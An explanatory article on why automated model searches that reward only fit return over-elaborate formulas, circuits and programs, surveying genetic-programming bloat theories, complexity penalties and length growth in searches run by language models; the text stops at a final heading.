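# Rewards that score only fit: why automated model search produces over-elaborate results, and how complexity can be penalised

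## What does it mean for a reward to leave out simplicity?

In model search, a computer proposes a candidate formula, electrical circuit or program, scores it, and uses the score to propose better candidates. Electrochemists use model search to find circuits that reproduce measurements on batteries, physicists to find short formulas for curves they can otherwise only compute numerically, and mathematicians to find programs that build large combinatorial objects. The score is called the reward, or fitness in evolutionary methods. In many searches it measures only fit quality, meaning how closely a candidate reproduces the data or how many tests it passes.

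Designers usually want a result that fits the data, is easy to read, runs efficiently, and works on data not used in the search. A reward that stands in for these goals but omits some of them is a proxy reward, and Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when an optimiser pushes hard on one. When the reward omits simplicity, the result typically has too many components (terms in a formula, elements in a circuit, lines in a program), some of which do nothing while others fit noise in the data.

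### The loop and three ways of running it

A search runs in rounds until the budget runs out or a candidate scores high enough. Each round proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to guide the next proposals. The scoring step often contains a smaller search, in which a numerical optimiser tunes the constants of each proposed structure, such as coefficients or resistances, so that the reward reflects the structure at its best.

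Genetic programming, which John Koza established in the early 1990s, keeps a population of formulas and uses the high-scoring ones as parents for new formulas. Each formula is a tree, with an operation at every branching point and variables or constants at the tips. Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026), in *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*, describe the usual ways of making offspring. Crossover swaps a random branch of one tree for a branch of another. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, changes a single node, or replaces a branch with one of its own sub-branches, which shortens the formula. Symbolic regression is the search for formulas that fit data. In its classical form, according to *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), fitting error determines which trees enter the next generation.

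Reinforcement learning trains an agent to build or edit a model one step at a time, by making well-rewarded choices more probable. In Deep Symbolic Optimization, one of two tools that Kunjir and colleagues compared, a neural network writes a formula symbol by symbol, starting at the root of its tree. Once every branch ends in a variable or a constant, an optimiser fits the constants and the formula earns

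$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \text{NRMSE}},$$

where NRMSE is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the target values. A perfect fit earns 1 and a very poor one close to 0. Nothing in $R$ refers to the length of the formula. Jaberi, Kurniawan and colleagues (2026), in *AutoREC*, apply reinforcement learning to equivalent circuits, which are networks of resistors and other elements whose electrical response imitates that of an electrochemical cell. Their agent changes one symbol of the circuit's description at a time. Their reward, unlike $R$, does deduct points for the number of elements and for deeply nested parallel branches.

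In the newest kind of search, a language model rewrites the programs. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced one such system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It places two earlier programs in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and the language model writes a new version. FunSearch runs the new program and stores it with its score, unless it crashes or exceeds its limits, in which case it is discarded. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later system, AlphaEvolve, likewise combines a language model that varies programs with an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, that acts as the fitness function. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, call such systems evolutionary coding agents. The four frameworks they examined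 differ in how they choose parent programs and what they include in the prompt, but all of them propose programs, evaluate them and feed the results back into the search.

### Why fit alone cannot favour the simpler candidate

Call model A a special case of model B if B can copy anything A does once some of B's constants take particular values. A straight line is a cubic whose squared and cubed terms have coefficient zero. An ideal capacitor is a special case of a constant-phase element, a circuit element with an adjustable exponent, and becomes one when the exponent equals 1. Let $E_A(a)$ be the error of A on the scoring data when its constants are $a$, and $E_B(b)$ the same for B. Then

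$$\min_b E_B(b) \le \min_a E_A(a).$$

Some setting of B reproduces the best-fitting version of A, so B's lowest error cannot be larger than A's. Any reward that rises as error falls, including $R$, therefore scores B at least as high as A. The inequality holds for any data, even data that A generated.

This applies to the best possible fit, which a real optimiser may miss. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) summarises earlier work reporting that redundant parameters can interfere with the fitting of constants and so hinder the search for an accurate formula. A large formula may then score below a smaller one that it contains. This is poor protection against over-elaborate formulas, because better optimisation of the constants removes it.

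The inequality allows ties, which are easy to construct. Suppose the data come from a 60-ohm resistor. One candidate is a single 60-ohm resistor, and another is three resistors of 10, 20 and 30 ohms in series. Resistances in series add, so both candidates present 60 ohms at every frequency, and no measurement across the two ends can distinguish them. Their errors are equal, and so is any reward computed from the errors. The same is true of 5, 5 and 50 ohms in series, or of sixty one-ohm resistors.

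Automated searches can return models with redundant parts. Training episodes in AutoREC start by default from two, three or four resistors in series, and Jaberi and colleagues note that finished circuits may still contain groups of resistors, capacitors or inductors that reduce to a single element. They supply a routine that merges them afterwards. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* summarises tests in which popular programs returned formulas with redundant parameters, to varying degrees. Systematic algebraic rewriting removed almost all of these parameters.

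Because the candidates tie on fit, any preference for the single resistor has to come from something else. FunSearch, for example, groups programs whose scores agree on every input, and a separate rule then picks the shorter programs in a group more often. A tie alone does not push a search towards the larger candidate. Theories of bloat, which is growth in size without a matching gain in fit, try to explain why searches drift that way.

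When the data contain noise, the larger model usually fits them better than the smaller one. Suppose we have five measurements of a quantity that follows the line $y = x$, with small errors that happen to leave the best-fitting line exactly on the true one.

| $x$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured $y$ | −2.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | |
| Best line (and true value) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
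| Best cubic | −2.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The cubic passes through all five points and scores $R = 1$. The true line misses four of them and scores about 0.91. At $x = 3$, where nobody has taken a measurement, the cubic is wrong by 1.4, seven times the largest measurement error. This is overfitting, in which a model matches the noise in the scoring data and so fits new data poorly.

### Redundant, noise-fitting and required components

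Written out in full, the best cubic is

$$y = 0 + 0.717x + 0x^2 + 0.083x^3,$$

and its terms have very different claims to a place in the formula. The squared term is a redundant component. Delete it and every prediction stays as it was. The cubed term is a noise-fitting component: delete it, refit the rest, and the total squared error on the five points rises from 0 to 0.10 while the prediction at $x = 3$ moves from 4.4 to the correct 3. The data require the linear term. Without it the best remaining formula has a squared error of 0.57 on the old points and predicts 7.3 at the new one.

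The result of the test depends on whether the remaining parts are refitted. Without refitting, removing the 10-ohm resistor from the chain of three looks like a real loss, because the total falls to 50 ohms. Adjusting the other two resistances brings it back to 60.

Redundant components are easy to identify in principle, because algebra or circuit theory can expose them without new data. It is harder to tell a component that fits noise from one that is required, because both lower the error on the scoring data and so raise the reward. Distinguishing them takes fresh data, an estimate of the noise, or an assumption about the true model. Jaberi and colleagues estimate the noise by first fitting each spectrum with a generic model that any physically consistent measurement should satisfy. They then set the error at which their agent may stop relative to the error of that fit. The amount of data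 matters too. A very slight true curvature cannot be detected from five noisy points, and leaving it out may even improve predictions, but with five million points the extra term could be required.

A long formula is therefore not necessarily over-elaborate. Kunjir and colleagues worked on Stirling's formula, the standard approximation to the logarithm of a factorial. Its remainder can be written exactly as a continued fraction, with fractions nested inside fractions. Starting from a known part of this expansion, Deep Symbolic Optimization recovered the next two levels. Both levels make the formula longer, but they are part of the exact expansion. The training values came from exact mathematics, so there was no measurement noise to fit.

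### Reasons for wanting simplicity

Of the reasons to prefer simpler models, better prediction has the most statistical work behind it. Complex models can fit existing data perfectly but often predict new data badly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on Ockham's razor, the family of principles on which simplicity counts in a theory's favour. In 1973, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike formalised this idea with an estimate of predictive accuracy that combines a model's fit with its number of adjustable parameters.

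People also want to understand what a search has found. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) notes that good scientific explanations generally account for many observations with few principles. Readable programs can also lead to better results, as they did with FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were using it to look for admissible sets, from which mathematicians build large collections of points with no three in a line. When they read one of the programs, they noticed that it treated the coordinates in symmetric groups. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which raised the best known lower bound on how fast such collections can grow from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

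Complex results are also harder to use. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that large trees take up memory and slow down every evaluation. A physicist may need to integrate, differentiate or invert a formula by hand, which is harder when the formula is long. A program of a few lines generates all 237,984 vectors in one of the FunSearch sets.

These reasons do not always point to the same complexity measure, the number that a search would penalise. The chain of three resistors predicts exactly as well as the single one and takes almost no extra computation to evaluate, but it could mislead a chemist into looking for three physical processes where there is one. By contrast, a formula such as $\sin(1000x)$ is very short, but it completes about 159 full waves between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so a tiny error in $x$ ruins the prediction. Some experimental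 evidence supports treating size and behaviour separately. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares several complexity measures over 58 datasets and concludes that performance on new data depends more on functional complexity, a property of how the model's output behaves, than on size. The two are still related, since minimising the paper's own functional measure also cut the median tree size from about 55 to 20.

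The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* makes a related distinction between elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and parsimony, the number of kinds of thing it postulates. The two can conflict in circuit models. Jaberi and colleagues left ideal capacitors off their reference agent's parts list because constant-phase elements can represent them. This leaves fewer kinds of element, but every true capacitor then has an unnecessary exponent.

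### Rewards that are silent about size and rewards that pay for it

A reward can be written as $F + bC$, where $F$ is fit quality and $C$ is a measure of complexity. Deep Symbolic Optimization's reward has $b = 0$, so a larger candidate can score higher, as the cubic did, only by fitting better. AutoREC's reward in effect has a negative $b$, which penalises complexity. A positive $b$ rewards size directly, and this changes the remedy. Any complexity penalty, however small, breaks the tie between one resistor and three when $b$ is zero, but when $b$ is positive, a penalty smaller than $b$ per unit of $C$ only reduces the bonus for size.

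Human ratings of AI-written answers, which developers use to train language models, are the best-documented case of a reward that favours length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature they measured. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69. Raters may partly have been rewarding content, since they also perceived longer answers as more informative. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the figure for length fell to 1.84 but stayed clearly positive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that training on human preferences directly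 causes models to write longer answers.

The strength of the preference for longer answers varies a good deal between datasets. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the answers people chose averaged about 956 characters and the ones they rejected about 940. Developers have trained some recent reward models, the networks that predict human ratings, on data curated to remove this preference. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), this can even leave the opposite bias, with concise wrong answers scoring above correct ones.

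## Why does a search add parts that do nothing?

Programs can grow even when length earns no reward. In the early 1990s, genetic programming researchers noticed that the average program in a population often stayed roughly the same size for a number of generations, then began to grow fast with little or no rise in fitness. This kind of growth is called bloat. Not all growth counts as bloat, since runs usually start from small random programs and a hard problem may need bigger ones.

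When a larger and a smaller program fit equally well, the score favours neither, so something else must make the search favour larger programs. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but none is generally accepted as a complete explanation.

### Growth needs selection

In *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, Tackett (1994) measured program size under six breeding schemes. The task was to assemble one particular expression, with partial credit for its fragments. Parents were drawn at random or chosen by one of two kinds of tournament, in which the fittest of six randomly drawn programs becomes a parent. Tackett ran each of these three selection methods with ordinary crossover and again with brood recombination, in which each pair of parents produces ten offspring and only the best two survive.

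Average program size grew in proportion to selection pressure, meaning how strongly the scheme favoured fitter programs. The only setup without growth chose parents at random and used ordinary crossover, so fitness played no part. Programs did grow when parents were chosen at random but brood recombination was used, because keeping the best two of ten offspring is a form of selection. The evidence covers only the first few generations. After that, growth levelled off because program size had a hard limit and because a perfect answer to the task could contain nothing extra.

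Similarly, Stringer and Wu found that in genetic algorithms whose candidates are strings of varying length, average length fell when they removed selection, and also when selection acted on a property that length did not influence. So shuffling and altering programs is not enough to make them grow without selection by fitness, even though the fitness score does not include size.

### More long versions than short ones

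Langdon and Poli (1997) argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that searches add useless parts because, when candidates can vary in length, a given solution usually has many more long versions than short ones. A search that has stopped finding improvements mostly finds new versions of the best behaviour so far, and most of those are long.

Suppose the symbols A, B and C, in that order, solve a problem, and the language also has a symbol N that does nothing. Any string with A, B and C in order and N everywhere else also solves the problem. There are $\binom{n}{3}$ such strings of length $n$, one for each choice of three positions for A, B and C.

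| Length | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 56 | 84 | 120 |

That makes 330 versions up to length 10. One is minimal, and 260 of them, or 79%, have length 8 to 10.

The number of versions matters only if the search can move between them. Suppose each step is equally likely to insert an N at a random place or delete a random symbol, and the search undoes any step that breaks the solution or makes it longer than ten symbols. Below ten symbols, every insertion is kept. A deletion is kept only if it removes an N, which has probability $(n-3)/n$ at length $n$. That is zero at length 3, one half at length 6 and 70% at length 10. In the long run this search visits all 330 versions equally often, so it spends 79% of its time at lengths 8 to 10. If it also kept broken strings, insertions and deletions would balance, and length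 would have no tendency to rise except near the limits. Rejecting broken strings therefore produces the upward tendency, and selection plays the same role in Tackett's result.

Real languages have far more ways to pad a program than a single N. Langdon writes in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that, above some threshold size, the proportion of programs at each fitness level hardly changes with length. The total number of programs grows roughly exponentially with length, so the number at each fitness level does too.

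Langdon and Poli tested the argument on the Santa Fe trail, a standard problem in which an evolved program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. Using only mutation, they compared runs with and without selection and traced the growth to selection by fitness. Langdon (1998) then tried the same problem with simulated annealing and two kinds of hill climbing, which repeatedly alter a single program instead of breeding a population. Programs bloated under a mutation with no bias in length, as the counting argument predicts, but the single-program searches did not bloat under a length-neutral mutation.

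However, populations bloated under both mutations. Langdon concluded that competition between programs also causes bloat, because longer programs can usually reproduce more accurately. The counting argument does not explain this effect, because it describes where acceptable programs are but not how one program displaces another.

### Useless code as protection

Crossover usually cuts a program at a random point. If any cut within working code lowers fitness, every cut damages a program made up of only ten working nodes. With 90 useless nodes added, only one cut in ten does damage, so 90% of the offspring match their parent. Once improvements have become rare, the programs that spread are those whose offspring are no worse than themselves. This favours long programs, and because they tend to have long offspring, the advantage repeats in each generation. Genetic programmers credit this explanation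 to Andrew Singleton and call the useless stretches introns, after the non-coding stretches inside genes.

This explanation implies that padding protects working nodes only when the number of changes per program stays fixed as the program grows. Langdon reports Poli's observation that the advantage disappears if every node has the same fixed chance of mutating. With a 1% chance per node, ten working nodes all escape mutation about 90% of the time, whether the program has 10 nodes or 10,000.

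The mechanism is not specific to crossover, and *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* gives some evidence of this. In it, Wolfgang Banzhaf and Illya Bakurov expected more bloat when crossover was frequent, but they found larger trees with 80% mutation and 20% crossover than with the proportions reversed. They attribute this to mutation being the more destructive operator on their problems, so that trees grew in response to greater damage. Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn had reported in 2002 that more mutation led to more growth.

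Tackett had rejected the protection account because growth was faster with brood recombination, which discards damaged offspring and so should reduce the need for padding and slow growth. The test is less decisive than it looks, because brood recombination also adds selection pressure, which Tackett's own data link to growth. That added pressure could have increased growth by more than the reduced need for protection slowed it.

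*The Evolution of Size and Shape* (1999), a later paper by Langdon, Poli, Soule and James Foster, tested the protection explanation in several experiments and found it only partly right. Langdon adds that people had predicted exponential growth because the advantage repeats, but that tree-based runs do not grow exponentially.

### Hitchhiking

Tackett suggested instead that useless code spreads by being attached to useful code. A small expression that raises fitness can sit inside any number of larger expressions that return the same result. When crossover passes on the useful expression intact, it usually passes on some of the surrounding code too. Researchers had already seen this in genetic algorithms with fixed-length strings, where they called it hitchhiking.

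Tackett recorded every subexpression in the population and ranked them by the highest average fitness of the programs that contained them, breaking ties by frequency. The task gave credit only for known fragments, so the true worth of each subexpression was certain. In a run that never found the full solution, only two of the nine top-ranked subexpressions had any worth, and the first-ranked one, the constant 3.360636, contributed nothing.

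This shows that useless code can look good statistically because of the code around it. Tackett noted that the hitchhikers seem to have reached their peak fitness late in the run, when only a few copies remained, so the ranking exaggerates how successful they were. The result is weaker evidence about size, because hitchhiking also occurs in strings of fixed length, where nothing can grow. Hitchhiking produces bloat only if there is another reason for the copied material to be larger than what it replaces.

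### Small removals and large insertions

One reason is the shape of the program tree. If a node has no effect on the output, nothing below it does either, so useless branches lie towards the tips of the tree and tend to be small. Suppose the useless branches of a program average two nodes, while branches in the population average six. A crossover that replaces a useless branch then adds four nodes on average without changing the program's behaviour. Crossovers that remove a large branch usually remove working code, and selection eliminates the resulting programs. Across all offspring, crossover adds as many nodes as it removes, but the survivors gain nodes on average. Soule and Foster called this removal bias.

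In a 1998 doctoral thesis, Soule tested removal bias and protection as causes of growth on three problems from very different fields. Protection caused some of the growth but could not account for all of it. Removal bias also occurred and was large enough to explain the rest. Soule found, too, that sparser trees grew faster.

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) counts the offspring damaged by crossover in a typical run on the six-input multiplexer, a logical function in which two inputs select which of the other four to output. In that run, 6,695 offspring scored below the maximum although both their parents had reached it. Of these, 3,428 were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 2,018 were larger and 1,249 were the same size. Damaging crossovers tended to remove more than they inserted, but the size of the parent had a much bigger effect,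 since 90% of those root-supplying parents were smaller than average. In an already bloated population, the size of the program therefore matters more than what a crossover removes from it, as the protection account would predict.

### How selection changes the average size

Subtree crossover moves code between programs without changing their total size. For example, swapping an entire five-node tree for a single node of another five-node tree produces offspring with one and nine nodes, which still average five. With any crossover that treats both parents symmetrically, only the choice of parents can therefore change the expected average size.

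The effect of that choice is easy to calculate when a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. In a population of $N$ programs with sizes $s_i$ and fitnesses $f_i$, program $i$ has probability $f_i/(N\bar f)$ of selection, where $\bar f$ is the mean fitness. The expected size of a selected program is $\sum s_i f_i/(N\bar f)$, which is the mean of size times fitness divided by the mean fitness. Subtracting the present mean size $\bar s$ gives

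$$\text{expected change in } \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,f)}{\bar f}.$$

Here the covariance is the mean of $s \times f$ minus the product of the two means. It is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. Langdon and Poli relied on the general form of this result, Price's theorem, which comes from evolutionary biology.

If three programs of sizes 5, 10 and 15 have fitnesses 1, 2 and 2, their chances of selection are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected size rises from 10 to $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$. The formula gives the same increase, since the covariance is $55/3 - 10 \times 5/3 = 5/3$, and dividing it by the mean fitness, also $5/3$, gives 1. The largest program is no fitter than the middle one, so all the growth comes from the smallest program's lower fitness. If that program also scored 2, the expected change would be zero.

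Under symmetric crossover, any cause of bloat must produce a positive covariance between program size and fitness. Removal bias makes smaller offspring less fit than larger ones. Protection makes long programs more likely to have undamaged descendants, which are then fitter members of the next generation. Covariant parsimony pressure controls bloat by using the same covariance to set a size penalty.

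Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007 that crossover itself creates the unfit small programs. Although it leaves the average size alone, it changes the spread of sizes. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, give the distribution towards which repeated crossover pushes a population. When every operation takes two inputs, the probability that a tree has $n$ operations is

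$$\Pr(n) = (1-2p)\binom{2n+1}{n}(1-p)^{n+1}p^n,$$

where the constant $p$ sets the average. A tree with $n$ operations has $2n+1$ nodes. At $p = 1/3$ the average tree has 11 nodes, but 22% of trees consist of a single node and 37% have three nodes or fewer.

A one-node tree, which is a single variable or constant, rarely solves an interesting problem. Suppose that one-node trees score zero and all other trees tie. Selection then chooses only among the larger trees, so one round raises the expected mean size from 11 nodes to 13.9. Crossover spreads the sizes out again, producing more tiny trees for selection to reject, and the average keeps rising. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, Dignum and Poli predicted that growth would be more severe if crossover had time to spread the sizes before selection began.

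This account, known as crossover bias, fits Tackett's result, because without selection the tiny trees stay in the population and keep the average size from rising. It cannot explain bloat in hill climbing or in populations that use only mutation. Its predicted distribution of tree sizes is also only approximately right under selection. In Langdon's multiplexer runs, it matched the peak and the tails reasonably well, but some groups of trees were more similar in size than predicted. Langdon took this as a sign that even weak selection by fitness still affected the population.

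### Runs of up to a million generations

Most experiments stop after about a hundred generations, and they usually limit program size. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon derived a law for how programs grow without such a limit, based on two observations. Trees under ordinary crossover gain depth at a roughly steady rate, about one level per generation in many problems. They also come to resemble random trees, and a random binary tree with $m$ operations has a depth of about $2\sqrt{\pi m}$. This means $m \approx \text{depth}^2/4\pi$, or about 80,000 operations for a tree 1,000 levels deep. Doubling the number of generations therefore doubles the depth and quadruples the size.

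Langdon expected trees to follow this quadratic law only once they were large, and to grow more slowly before then. In runs that fitted a fourth-degree polynomial, tree size grew in proportion to the number of generations (an exponent of 1.0) over the first 50 generations. When fitted over longer stretches, the exponent rose, reaching 1.9 by generation 400. In runs on the multiplexer problem, it reached only 1.5.

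In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved populations of 4,000, 500 and 48 programs to match $x^6 - 2x^4 + x^2$ at 48 points. The fitness score measured only the average error. A tree of 15 nodes, $(x \cdot x \cdot x - x)$ multiplied by itself, reproduces this target exactly, but the largest evolved trees had almost 400 million nodes.

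Memory limits ended most runs. All ten runs with populations of 4,000 programs hit a limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000. Of the eleven runs with 48 programs, four reached a million generations and the other seven ran out of memory because of bloat. The programs in one of those four stayed tiny, with more than 90% of the population settling on five-node trees that crossover could copy reliably. The rest grew unevenly, repeatedly expanding beyond 64 million nodes and then collapsing.

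Langdon and Banzhaf fitted power laws to the early growth in tree size, between generations 10 and 1,000. The exponents ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 in the largest population and from 1.4 to 2.2 in the middle one, so growth was mostly slower than quadratic. With an exponent of 1.2, as in their first run, trees become about 16 times as large when the number of generations increases tenfold.

Growth slows because differences in fitness, which selection depends on, become rare. Once a tree is enormous, most crossovers do not affect its output, and the whole population can end up with the same fitness. The covariance between size and fitness is then zero, and parents are in effect chosen at random. This happened in 30% of generations in a run with 500 programs. Even so, a little selection was enough to keep the trees growing. After the last improvement in that run, fewer than one offspring every two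 generations, on average, was less fit than the rest, but the average tree still doubled in size over nearly 3,000 generations.

The larger populations also kept finding better fits. With 4,000 programs, each run improved on its previous best between 389 and 3,583 times, usually by very small amounts. Some of the code in these trees therefore reduced the error, and not all of the growth was bloat. Still, only one of the ten runs reduced its average error to about one part in a billion, even though a 15-node tree would have had zero error.

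Langdon examined how the useless code was arranged in programs evolved on the multiplexer. At generation 400 of a typical run, one program with a perfect score had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. These working instructions clustered around the root, surrounded by a ring of evolved constants, which are branches whose output is the same for every input. For example, an input ANDed with its own opposite always gives 0, and that 0 ANDed with anything else still gives 0. Crossover can therefore change the other branch of the second AND without affecting the program's output. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of offspring differed from their parent only in code beneath such a constant. The useless code thus protected the working instructions from crossover, although this protection need not have been the original cause of the growth.

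Langdon also proposed a rough limit to bloat. The pressure to grow should fade once the expected number of damaging crossovers falls well below one per generation, which happens when tree size is around the population size multiplied by the size of the working core. Beyond this point, size follows a random walk, and a long enough run of decreases makes some trees small enough to be vulnerable to damaging crossovers again. With a core averaging 497 instructions, the limit would be about 250,000 for a population of 500 and about 25,000 for the populations of 50 that Langdon tested. The typical mean size over 100,000 generations was 42,507, so the estimate had the right order of magnitude, but individual trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. Whether an equivalent limit exists for problems with continuous scores remains open, because tiny gains in fit can keep selection active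 there.

### How much of a tree does any work?

Finding the working part is straightforward for logical functions because a program can try every input. Formulas with real-valued inputs need another method, and Banzhaf and Bakurov's *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* provides one. The paper distinguishes the genotype, the whole tree that crossover and mutation alter, from the phenotype, the smaller tree that determines the whole tree's behaviour.

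Their algorithm uses numbers the search has already calculated. Evaluating a tree on the training data requires evaluating every branch, which produces a list of outputs for each branch, one per data point. The algorithm compares these lists for every pair of branches. It takes the largest branch that has an equivalent elsewhere in the tree, replaces it with its smallest equivalent, and repeats until no pairs remain. If a tree contains both $X + X + X$ and $3 \times X$, the shorter one replaces the longer, even if they are in different parts of the tree. The algorithm can replace a large branch that returns the value of $X$ with $X$ in one step, without simplifying its contents first.

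The exact version merges two branches if the distance between their outputs rounds to zero at five decimal places. The approximate version also merges branches whose outputs are close. Its threshold is a chosen percentile, from 2.5% to 20%, of the distances between all pairs of branches in the tree.

Banzhaf and Bakurov applied both versions to populations of 100 trees on five real-world datasets, with 30 runs of 100 generations and no limit on tree depth. They monitored the search without changing it.

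| Version of the tree | Average size compared with the whole tree |
|---|---|
| Exact working tree | 2 to 3 times smaller |
| Approximate working tree | 10 to 20 times smaller |

The exact figure implies that at least half of an average tree could be removed without changing its output on the training data. Some of what the algorithm removes is long-winded code that does affect the output, so the figure measures redundancy in general, not only dead branches. A reduced tree that matches the original on the training data may also differ from it on other data. The working trees grew too, though much more slowly than the whole trees.

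The larger reduction does not mean that 90% or more of a good formula does nothing. Approximation improved the population's average fit on both training and test data, but it hurt the best trees, which are the ones a user would want. In one example, the rougher settings reduced a good formula to a single node.

The populations also contained far fewer behaviours than trees. With frequent mutation, nearly all the trees in a population differed from one another throughout the run, but after 40 to 50 generations there were about 15 to 25 distinct trees among their approximate working versions. We would expect this from the counting argument, since the search keeps finding new ways to write what it already has.

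### Which explanations need crossover?

| Explanation | Needs crossover? | Conditions for growth |
|---|---|---|
| More long versions than short ones | No | Edits with no bias towards short candidates, and rejection of worse results |
| Protection | No | Random damage that does not increase with size, and competition between candidates |
| Hitchhiking | Yes, in Tackett's form | Copying useful code together with its surroundings |
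| Removal bias | Not strictly | Replacing a branch with one of unrelated size |
| Crossover bias | Yes | Swapping branches, and a minimum size below which programs do badly |

Mutation can meet the condition for removal bias if it replaces small useless branches with new ones of any size. A looser kind of hitchhiking can occur wherever a search copies a successful candidate whole, since the copy includes the original's useless parts. The counting and protection explanations do not require programs to be trees. One simulation represented each program only by its fitness and its amounts of active and inactive code, and changed those amounts by a mutation with no bias in size. The programs grew as both explanations predict.

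Reinforcement learning has no crossover, so only explanations that don't depend on it can apply. An agent that edits a finished model, as AutoREC's does, resembles the search that inserted and deleted N's. If its reward measured only fit, adding a resistor in series would not lower the reward once the constants were refitted, but deleting a required element would. Random exploration would therefore tend to enlarge the circuit. Protection should matter less, because training makes the agent's edits less random and a single agent does not compete with a population.

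An agent that writes each candidate from the beginning can start with a strong bias towards short strings. Suppose that an untrained agent chooses at each step, with equal probability, among A, B, C, N and a stop signal. A string of length $n$ then has probability $(1/5)^{n+1}$, so each extra N makes a given version five times less likely. Of the times this agent produces one of the 330 correct versions of up to ten symbols, only about 1% give a version of length 8 to 10, compared with 79% for the editing search, and 41% give the minimal version. Langdon and Poli explicitly assume a search without a length bias, so their argument does not carry over directly to this agent. Training can weaken or reverse the bias, depending on which strings the agent finds and reinforces. The experiments on bloat described here used evolutionary search, hill climbing or simulated annealing, so for reinforcement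 learning these effects remain predictions.

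## Do searches run by language models over-elaborate too?

Crossover cuts programs at random, regardless of which branches are useful. A language model reads the program before changing it, so it could in principle remove the useless parts in every rewrite. Some searches run by language models still produce code several times longer than it needs to be, while in others the code hardly grows.

### Growth with and without length control

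*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared searches with and without a limit on code length. In both, a language model evolved selection operators, the routines that choose parents in genetic programming. Each candidate was Python code that takes a population of formulas, with their errors and sizes, and returns a list of parents. To score a candidate, the system ran a small symbolic regression search with it on each of four datasets. The score was the average $R^2$, the share of the variation in held-back data that the resulting formulas explained. The length of the operator's code did not affect this score.

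The search kept 20 operators and ran for 20 generations. In each generation, the language model wrote 19 new operators by combining pairs of existing ones, and one by altering the best. Without any control on length, the average operator kept getting longer while the best score stalled. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to language models' tendency to write long or intricate code, and suggest that the surplus code can itself stall a search.

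Their remedy has two parts. The prompt asks for at most 30 lines of code, and because models do not always comply, length also affects which operators survive. One operator dominates another if it scores at least as high and is no longer. Each operator is ranked by

$$s(B) = -\sum_{A \text{ dominates } B} \text{similarity}(A,B),$$

where the similarity compares the code of the two operators, and the search keeps the 20 with the highest $s$. A long operator therefore loses most when a shorter one does the job at least as well in much the same way. If the shorter one works differently, the long operator loses less, which preserves variety.

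Zhang and colleagues then switched off parts of the system. The table shows the effect of length control with two language models, with and without advice in the prompt on what makes a good selection operator. None of these runs used the system's method of pairing parents with complementary strengths.

| Language model and prompt | Lines, with control | Lines, without | Score, with control | Score, without |
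|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, design advice | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini, design advice | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Without control, the code was about two to six times as long and scored no better, which is bloat by the usual definition. The scores were no worse either, so the extra code does not seem to have limited the scores the search could eventually reach. But the searches without control used many more tokens, the units of text for which providers charge, and Zhang and colleagues report that scores rose faster with control.

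The exact ratios are uncertain, because most entries are medians of three runs and the lengths without control vary widely. The figure of 222 lines comes from a single run, because the other two did not finish within 24 hours. Switching off the control also changed how the search chose survivors, so that new operators replaced all the old ones except the best. Some of the difference in length could come from that change.

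The 30-line limit in the prompt was not enough by itself, as the median length exceeded it in every setting with control. The full system, with complementary pairing, scored 0.86 with 48 lines on GPT-4.1 Mini and 47 lines on GPT-5 Mini. Its best operator outperformed nine expert-designed operators on 116 other datasets. That operator also favours small formulas, in line with the design advice.

Programs can grow when a search combines them. The easiest way to merge two programs is to keep both and add a rule for switching between them, and three rounds of this turn 30-line programs into ones of at least 240 lines. Zhang and colleagues show that a language model can blend two parent programs instead. In their example, both parents divide a penalty on formula size by some number. One parent's divisor rises smoothly from 1 to 6 during the run, and the other's is always 10. The child divides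 by 5 in the first half of the run and by 10 in the second. The child is far shorter than a program that keeps both parents, though it adds a branch that neither parent had.

### Smaller growth in EvoTrace

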